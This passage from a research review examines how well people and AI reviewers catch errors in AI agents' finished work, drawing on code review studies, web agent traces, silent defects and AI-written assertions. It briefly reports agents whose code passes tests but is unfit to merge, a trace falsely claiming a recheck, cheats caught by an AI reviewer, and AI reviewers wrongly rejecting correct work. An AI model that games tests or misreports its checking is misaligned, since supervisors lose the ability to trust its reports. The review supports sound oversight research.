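Airport security software plants fake guns and explosives in X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 people did 150 ordinary searches for a T or an O twice, once with 50 planted targets mixed in and once without. They found 75.6% of the real targets with the planted ones and 68.0% without, with no increase in false alarms.

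Planting targets helped people find about two more of the 30 real ones, but it took 50 extra searches. In another of the experiments, planting only one type of target made people no better at finding the other type. A firm could plant missing refunds and wrong account numbers in the expenses spreadsheet, as long as it removed them before paying anyone, but this would do little to help people find a kind of mistake that nobody had thought of. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

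Many other ideas have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, splitting the image in half, and making people wait before they could answer. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, though it also produced more false alarms.

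### From search images to an agent's work

Permission prompts are the closest match to these experiments. They come often, take a second or two to answer and are nearly always harmless. Going by the experiments, people should catch fewer bad requests as a long session of prompts goes on. Fleck and Mitroff's result also suggests a simple improvement: hold each approved action for a few seconds so that the supervisor can take back her answer. Unlike the forced wait that failed, this gives her time after the click, when people tend to notice a slip.

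Checkpoints and final checks cover many steps at once, so each review is more likely to include an error, and finding errors more often gives supervisors a reason to keep looking. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, a prompt for a single step has a 1% chance of involving an error. The chance of at least one error is 18% for a checkpoint covering 20 steps and 33% for a final check covering 40.

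However, she then has to find one wrong cell among hundreds, so the final check is still a search for something rare. If the agent improves until only one finished spreadsheet in a hundred has an error, prevalence is back to 1%, and she has more to read each time. Moving the check to the end gives her fewer decisions to make, but she can still stop looking too soon.

Judging a report or a code change otherwise differs a lot from looking for a T among Ls. It takes minutes rather than seconds, so slips of the finger matter less, and the work is more varied, so attention may not fade as quickly as it does in Mackworth's clock test. Radiology is a better comparison, and radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers under normal conditions. But they know what they are looking for and have it in front of them, whereas an omission such as the hotel refund leaves nothing for the office manager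 to see.

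## Code review studies: how well people judge a finished change

Programmers regularly have to find omissions in finished work because they review one another's code. In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal version in which a team met to inspect the code. Most reviewers now work alone in a web browser, at a time they choose.

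A programmer usually submits a proposed change as a pull request, which has three parts: a diff that shows the old and new lines side by side, a description of what the change is for, and tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check that it does what it should. A reviewer can stop a mistake until the change is accepted, or "merged". Coding agents hand over their work in the same form, so research on code review is the longest record of how well people judge this kind of finished work.

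### What reviewers find

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that the most common reason programmers and managers at Microsoft gave for reviewing code was to find defects. But of the 570 review comments it classified, only about one in seven concerned a defect, usually a small logic error. About twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) found that programmers at Google valued review largely for keeping code readable and teaching colleagues. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites earlier research in which 75% of review findings concerned future maintenance rather than how the program works now.

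Nobody knows how many defects the reviewed changes contained, so these findings don't prove that reviewers miss many of them. To measure this, researchers have planted defects and counted how many the reviewers caught.

### Large changes and fast reading

The best-known advice about the size of a change comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which describes about 2,500 reviews by 50 programmers at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when a change was large and when they read quickly. Cohen recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than about 500 lines an hour. The book's publisher, SmartBear, sells code review software, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The study counted only the defects that reviewers reported, and large changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with.

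A controlled experiment supports the advice about size. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review three changes to a text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines of code with 3 defects in the small change, 233 lines with 10 defects in one large change, and 490 lines with 9 defects in the other. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

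Some defects are harder to spot than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often developers found a single type, in which the code passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of the developers found it. In the first of the two large changes they reviewed, only 36% found a mistake of the same type. Everyone reviewed the small change first, but tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap, because developers found these mistakes about as often in the second large change as in the first.

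People also read the large changes faster. Based on average times, they covered about 220 lines an hour in the small change, 520 in the shorter large one and 1,230 in the longer one. Much of the longest change was code that had only been moved, which is easier to skim. People found 35% of the defects in each large change, so speed can't fully explain why they did worse on large changes. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether people had too much to keep in mind or decided to put in less effort.

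Some defects are delocalized, meaning that a reviewer has to combine information from several places to see them. The overlooked hotel refund in the expenses task is one, because the claim looks right until someone compares it with the card statement. Reviewers who scored higher on a test of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, tended to find more delocalized defects, though the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.24). Scores did not correlate with how many other defects reviewers found.

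Reviewers may also miss more bugs in very small changes. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and checked whether a later bug fix changed the same files. Files were least likely to need such a fix when the request covered around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. The researchers suggest that a tiny change may not give the reviewer enough context. But more than half of the files had a later fix, so later fixes are a crude measure of what reviewers missed. Another possible explanation is that programmers make many tiny changes to files that were already troublesome.

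The evidence about attention is more direct. With each extra file in a review request, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, the odds would be about 60% lower with ten extra files.

### Which file comes first

Most review tools list files alphabetically. In more than half of reviews, reviewers start with the first file shown (Bacchelli, 2022). A file called "Payments" may get less attention than one called "Addresses" just because of its name.

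*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown later drew fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and other differences. The researchers then had 106 people review a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. None of the participants knew in advance that there were bugs.

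One bug was in a shop's discount rule. A comment above the code said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug doubled the shipping cost to the United Kingdom. When its file came first, 52% of people found the bug, compared with 43% when it came last. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the effect of position is well supported only for the discount bug.

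The overall detection rate may matter more than the effect of position. Each bug was visible in a file of about 45 lines, yet only about half of the participants found each one, and 30 of the 106 found neither. Most of those asked afterwards thought position had made no difference to them (73% for the discount bug), although on average they had kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

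Reviewing code in a better order might help, but there is little evidence for any particular order. Baum and colleagues compared orders that kept related pieces of code together with orders that scattered them. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour when related code was together and 7.0 when it was scattered, but results varied so much between people that the difference could easily be chance. More people did say that the scattered version was the more complicated one.

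### Checklists and tests

Researchers later used the same three changes to test checklists on 67 professional Java developers, most of whom rarely reviewed code. Some had an 18-item checklist, others had a version that led them through the code step by step, and the rest had no help. The plain checklist seemed to help with the most complex change and the step-by-step version with the simplest, but neither helped consistently. The step-by-step version also added about half an hour to the session.

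Performance was poor in every group. These developers found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, while the earlier, more experienced participants found 59%. They also got many questions about the code wrong. A checklist can show people where to look, but it is not much use if they do not understand the code. This is worrying for people who ask agents for work they could not do themselves.

Reviewers can also start with a change's tests, which show what the author expects the code to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), 92 developers carried out 154 reviews. Some saw the tests first, some saw the production code (the code users run) first, and some saw only the production code. The table compares the two groups that saw both the tests and the production code.

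| Share found | Tests first | Production code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the production code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintenance problems in the production code | 8% | 21% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintenance problems in the tests | 18% | 13% |

Only the second and third rows show statistically significant differences. When people read the tests first, they found more than twice the share of test bugs but fewer of the maintenance problems elsewhere. Reviews took about seven minutes in either order, so people seem to have shifted their attention more than increased it.

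That can still be a good trade-off when the tests are the main evidence that the work is right, because a faulty test may pass faulty code every time it runs. But only 18% of the 103 developers in a separate survey by Spadini and colleagues said they always or almost always began with the tests. Many thought the tests were less important, and some reviewed the files in the order the tool listed them.

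People may be less inclined to examine tests that run automatically. FORRT's *When testing meets code review* describes a 2026 replication by Sun and colleagues, who studied projects that adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests on every change. After adoption, reviewers talked less about defects and about better tests. A passing result may make reviewers feel that someone has checked the right things, even though it doesn't show that.

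### When agents write most of the changes

The experiments above gave people as much time as they wanted, but reviewers at work have a queue, and AI has made it longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

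| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

The number of requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, and silent approvals roughly doubled. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes as before went through without any human review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

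Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all requests. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, since reverts should have become more common if reviewers had begun to let through much more bad code. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

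The revert rate is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. People revert a change only after someone notices a defect, so the rate leaves out silent defects like the one that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants often overlooked. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimated that AI use multiplied each developer's bug fixes at the company by 2.6 and all requests by 1.8, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. Code that is hard to maintain may also not cause trouble for years.

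The company is also unusual because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects. Still, data from elsewhere also suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations that work on AI, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46% for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person together with an AI system closed without an explicit review.

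Comments fell almost as far on code that people wrote themselves as on AI-written code, so trust or distrust of AI can't be the main reason. Reviewers may have less time for each change, or an automated reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may not leave one. In He's data, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

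### Asking an AI to explain the code

Many reviewers now use AI themselves to deal with the review queue. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used it to understand a change or guide their review. This creates some new work, since 89% also checked whether AI comments on a request were valid.

Reading an explanation can take more effort than the reader notices. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students studied six short pieces of Java code, three with a chatbot to consult and three without. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond to such signals more slowly when their main task is more demanding.

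Reaction times were 11.2% longer with the chatbot. The researchers had excluded periods when students were typing, so typing does not explain the difference. Reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the quiz that followed, when the chatbot was no longer available. The effort students reported on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and neither did their quiz scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without.

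The students scored so well on their own that the chatbot had little room to help, and it might be more useful for difficult code. The quiz tested whether people understood the code, not whether they could find bugs in it. Using a chat window, where the reader has to think of questions and move between two screens, may also take more effort than reading a short explanation beside the code. But the result is still a reason to be careful with every workload questionnaire in research on oversight, because people may not notice all the effort a tool requires.

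Students also used the explanations in different ways. Some used the chatbot only to confirm what they had already worked out, and most read its overview alongside the code. About a quarter read the overview instead of the code, and one of these students said the long explanations had made them miss vital information. White and colleagues did not compare these groups' performance, but skipping the code seems the riskiest habit in a review, where the explanation may come from the same kind of model that made the mistake.

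### Changes that pass their tests

Even if reading is slow and unreliable, a supervisor who accepts whatever passes the tests may accept code that isn't ready to merge. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but on reading those changes, METR found that none was fit to merge as it stood. Typical problems were untidy code and missing tests and documentation.

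That study used a small sample and an early agent. METR followed it with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that counts a solution as correct if it passes certain tests. Maintainers of some of the projects judged the changes as they would a colleague's, and would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

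Maintainers are not a perfect standard either. When they judged human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which ones these were, they approved only about two thirds of them. METR's estimate of one half allows for this. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human author normally would, so the result doesn't mean that half of their work was useless.

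These agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better. Benchmarks have also begun to consider whether a maintainer would merge an AI-written change. The coding company Cognition launched one that grades changes this way, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in Anthropic's comparison a month later, at 49.1%. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but by this measure even a leading model produces a lot of work that a maintainer wouldn't merge.

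How much this matters depends on what the work is for. Maintainers reject some changes because the code is wrong and others because it would be hard to maintain. The second reason hardly applies to a spreadsheet that the office manager will use once. For her, the more important weakness of tests is that they check only the cases somebody thought of. If the agent doesn't know that refunds count, it will probably leave them out of both its calculations and its tests, and the tests will still pass.

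Tests and reviewers are therefore useful for different things. A test can run the discount rule for every membership level in less than a second, whereas about half of the reviewers in Fregnan's study missed the one level that was wrong. But a person has to specify the right discount for the test to check against.

### Handing over other kinds of work

Some of this applies directly to agents that don't write code. The expenses spreadsheet would be easier to check one employee at a time, with the claim, the receipt and the matching card entries next to each other. The hotel refund would then be a few lines away from the claim it belongs to, so the manager wouldn't have to remember one while looking for the other. Splitting the work further, for example into a separate review for each receipt, could hide the refund again.

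Items where a mistake could cost the most should come first. Payments to new payees could come before taxi receipts, regardless of alphabetical order. An agent could produce this order itself, but it may rank its own mistake as harmless, so simple rules such as "largest amounts first" are probably safer. The agent could also show the manager something like a diff of what had changed since last month's list of payees. The wrong J. Meyer might then stand out as an unfamiliar account number among three that she had paid before.

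She also needs to know what the agent was trying to do. Reviewers could find the discount bug because a note directly above the code gave the rule that the code broke. Without the note, the code would have looked like a sensible discount for levels 3 and 4. A line in the handoff such as "amount owed = claims minus refunds" would give her something to compare with the figures. If the line were only "amount owed = claims", she might notice that refunds were missing.

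Explanations can also have the opposite effect. In the Cisco study, reviewers reported fewer defects when authors had added notes to their changes before review. Cohen thinks the authors found their own mistakes while writing the notes, but the notes may also have steered reviewers past some problems. An agent can write a fluent justification without rechecking anything, so its supervisor has less reason to assume that it caught its mistakes while writing. A short statement of the rule is probably safer than a long argument that the agent followed it.

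She can also use tests that she understands, without needing a program. A few cases with the right answers are enough, such as a hotel claim with a partial refund. It would be best if she wrote them before the agent started, so that its misunderstandings don't affect them.

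## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

Researchers have recently given people finished code or web agents' answers to questions and counted how many of the errors they noticed. Detection rates mostly fell between 40% and 65%, and people were often confident about work in which they had missed an error. A code reviewer has a diff that shows every changed line, whereas a web agent's answer is often just a number or a name, with a long record of how the agent found it.

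### A family trip to the aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype web agent. Its standard trace lists the planned steps, describes each action, summarizes groups of actions and stores screenshots of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once, because many users want to do something else while an agent works. One task was to order a pizza, and one of nine completed attempts went wrong. Another was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizers. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes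 instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong.

Most of these wrong answers contained a hidden assumption. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

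An assumption like this can change the answer without making it look odd. Suppose, with invented prices, that residents pay $5 less than other visitors for an adult day ticket but the same for a pass. Two adults making four visits need eight day tickets, so passes would save a Seattle family $40 less than the agent reported. If the agent answered, say, $190 instead of $150, someone who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the agent had assumed anything about where the family lived.

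Whether the agent assumed that the family were residents seems to have depended on how the website worked. It consistently assumed they were for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, but not for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. A supervisor approving the agent's plan could hardly have predicted this difference.

The trace contained clues, but many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. They found it long and repetitive. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway.

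Some mistakes were also hard to define. Day tickets cost different amounts on different days, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. The researchers therefore chose questions with a definite answer for the later studies, which makes errors easier to count but leaves out many of the judgments people make in ordinary use.

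### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The second study tested three ways of shortening the trace. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether each answer was correct. All participants could still open the full trace.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the matching screenshots. The specification display listed requirements and assumptions separately. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the user wants the price of a Friday train, the agent must have searched for trains on a Friday. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but would have been hard to specify beforehand, such as whether a museum member will bring guests.

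| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is only weak evidence, because each display had its own three questions, two of them with wrong answers. The specification display may have had easier errors to find. One of its wrong answers listed five gyms near a museum when only two were close enough, which anyone can check on a map. The percentages also come from only 23 judgments per display, in which people caught 15 errors with the specification and 9 with the flowchart.

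Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted that response as correct for both wrong answers shown in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays. The citation display's 52% may therefore be too high.

The participants' explanations give a better reason to be wary of flowcharts. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a chart of the plan does not show that mistake.

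But people also struggled when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Eight of the 12 participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full trace came first on average. But it came last on average when all 12 ranked the displays by general preference.

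*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for diagrams. Twenty regular users of agents received an editable diagram of a finished run, showing the agent's operations and the data passed between them. They understood the run better and found more errors than in a comparison condition without the diagram. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flowchart result, because this study compared a diagram with no diagram, while the Magentic-UI study compared one with other summaries. Participants succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence. A diagram may help people find that evidence, even if it is poor evidence by itself.

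### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot.

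Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the questions between the two displays, which removes the main flaw of the second study. People had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
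| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time taken for all verdicts | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The difference came from right answers, two of which people wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. The new display therefore saved some time and may have reduced false alarms, but people caught no more errors with it.

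With so few participants, even these results are uncertain. The effect on accuracy could plausibly be anything from moderate harm to a large benefit, and the time saved in finding errors could be zero. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is slightly better supported, though it could also be close to zero.

The check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. One participant complained that the check mark made the system look 100% confident. Another accepted a set of results because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense, using the specification much as others had used the flowchart.

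Missing information was a problem with both displays. For one question, the agent had to find the highest-rated film with Isabelle Adjani that was under two hours long and available from a particular video service. The agent answered that no film met the criteria, but *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To catch this error, a person has to look for something the agent didn't find. Every participant said on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, and one pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

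Many participants redid the task in the browser. That may have hidden a difference between the displays, since people who redo a task depend less on how the trace looks. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so both detection rates are probably higher than they would be outside the study.

### Silent defects in code that passed its checks

People can check code by running it and seeing what happens, an advantage they don't have with a web search. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people use this advantage. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks, and a coding agent wrote the solutions. For every person, two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a silent defect, and two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. The researchers told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct solution. Participants could read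 and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate varied greatly between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing function that ignored refunds. For a member with an approved charge of €50 and an equal refund, the faulty code returns 50 instead of 0.

Only one of 12 people fixed a timetable function that was supposed to combine overlapping classes. The function also combined back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Testing it with back-to-back classes would have exposed the defect, but testing it with classes an hour apart would not have. Refunds may have been easier to think of than back-to-back classes because the billing task mentioned them.

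Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each case. In 65 of the 71, they did more than run the compulsory checks. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by other routes. The remaining 43 cases failed at different points:

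| Where checking stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but didn't recognize the defect | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, nobody had examined a risk specific to the task. When people had evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it about three quarters of the time. This suggests that supervisors need help deciding what to test more than they need reminders to test. One of the general checks was asking the agent to "check the code", which leaves the choice of test to the system that made the mistake.

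Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure, since it was high in 79% of the failures. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed, but their confidence ratings hardly changed. In the second half of the experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4.22 on average when they had fixed a silent defect and 3.94 when they had missed one.

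Asking people to rate how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how sure they were. The average thoroughness rating was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. A firm whose supervisors sign off an agent's work could learn more by asking what they checked than how sure they are.

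People's success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They did extra checks equally often in both halves, but the later checks were more relevant and people interpreted the results better. Practice may explain this, or people may have become suspicious after seeing how they had done. One participant said they suspected a trap after failing a task.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task whose checks had failed, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct solution came in between, they fixed the defect in 1 of 11. This fits the older finding that people monitor a machine less closely when it works reliably. However, the 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, people did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those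 that came before one (39%). The result is too weak to design a product around, for example by staging small failures to keep supervisors alert.

Success rates rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The overall success rate of 39% may overstate how well people would do in ordinary work, because two thirds of the agent's solutions were defective, which gave people reason to be suspicious. But at least one participant felt the tasks were unimportant and would have checked more if a mistake had mattered.

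### Approving checks that an AI wrote

If people choose poor tests, an AI model could write the tests and a person could approve them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers can judge such tests well enough to approve them. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't, so reading one should be easier than reading the whole program.

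In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, read short functions that they could assume were correct. Each function came with an AI-written assertion about its result, and the programmers had to decide whether the assertion was right. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their sensitivity, d′, was about 0.6, far below the 1.6 of the imaginary supervisor who checks lightly. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

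One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the result should be [1]. The faulty assertion required [1, 1], so it would have raised an error about a correct result. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. This was the largest gap for any function in the study.

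Explanations in plain English did not help overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Some explanations were too loose, leaving out something the assertion required. For the function above, one described the result as sorted and containing items from both lists, but omitted that each item appears only once. People who read loose explanations judged less accurately than those who read exact ones, and they were more confident than people who had no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). An agent's closing summary leaves out details to save time, so it probably resembles the loose explanations more than the exact ones.

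Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. They did well when they could compare an assertion with the function's description piece by piece and see that something was missing. They looked for examples that would break an assertion mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. In the main experiment, participants took an average of 123 seconds to catch a faulty assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

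The assertions came from older models. Newer models would write fewer faulty ones, but the remaining faults would be no easier to see, and people usually get worse at finding faults when they are rarer. A worked example may be easier to approve than a general rule. For instance, the office manager could quickly confirm that a claim of €640 with a refund of €180 should come to €460. But Kaufman and colleagues didn't test examples of this kind.

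### Having an AI model check the work

Instead of approving tests, a supervisor could have another AI model review the finished work. Vaid's AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but Vaid didn't measure how often it rejected honest work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake and found that AI reviewers can reject a lot of good work.

In one experiment, five models reviewed restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food and good service at a low price. The reviewing model saw four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and another assistant's recommendation. Half of the recommendations were right, and the others failed one of the user's criteria. When a recommendation was wrong, the excerpts always included one that showed the error, such as a complaint about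 an $80 meal for two.

The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the trace. The model saw either no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each criterion, or a longer version of that walk-through that also claimed to have rechecked one particular criterion. Wrong recommendations failed that same criterion, so in those cases the claim was false. In half of the trials, each excerpt also had a label naming the restaurant it described.

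Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every trace length. In 98% of these cases, they also named the criterion that the restaurant failed. A false claim of having checked did not lead them to accept wrong recommendations. However, three models rejected many more correct recommendations when the trace was long. The table gives the results for excerpts without labels.

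| Reviewing model | Correct work rejected, no trace | Correct work rejected, longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

The changes for the two Claude models were small enough to be due to chance. For the five models together, false rejections rose from 39% to 60%, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The long traces made the models more likely to reject any work, good or bad, but didn't make them clearly better or worse at telling the two apart.

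Without labels, the models often rejected correct work on the grounds that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated this objection and reduced the false rejection rate under the longest trace from 96% to 65% for the Qwen model and from 58% to 30% for Gemma. Even with labels, longer traces led the three susceptible models to reject more correct work. They often treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it.

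For 1,000 unlabeled recommendations, half of them wrong, Chen and colleagues calculated that a detailed trace would prevent about 7 missed errors but add about 105 false rejections. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection, which might be true of a payment to a stranger but not of a restaurant tip. If a person has to look at everything the AI reviewer rejects, the extra rejections also use up the time the reviewer was supposed to save. The supervisor can't always use the reviewer's confidence to filter them out, because the Qwen model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected work (94 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted it (95).

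The detection rate would probably be lower for omissions, because the model always had the evidence against each wrong recommendation, whereas a reviewer that sees only the expenses spreadsheet can't know about the hotel's refund. The experiment also can't show whether long traces affect people and models differently, because no people judged the same recommendations. It does support giving an AI reviewer the result and clearly labeled evidence, and keeping the working agent's account short. Chen and colleagues suggest removing that account altogether when the reviewing model is susceptible.

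### What a finished piece of work should include

A supervisor can't count on serious mistakes to stand out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect. The users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. The study collected these opinions rather than measuring detection rates, but they fit the experiments above. The agent should therefore hand over information that helps the supervisor look for mistakes. The table lists five kinds of information, with invented examples from the expenses task.

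| What to include | Example | Evidence with people |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and whether the agent met each one | "Refunds subtracted: not checked" | Tested as part of the specification displays |
| Assumptions | "Two payees called J. Meyer, used the first" | Tested as part of the same displays |
| What the agent didn't find | "No receipt for two taxi rides" | Included in the final display, not tested separately |
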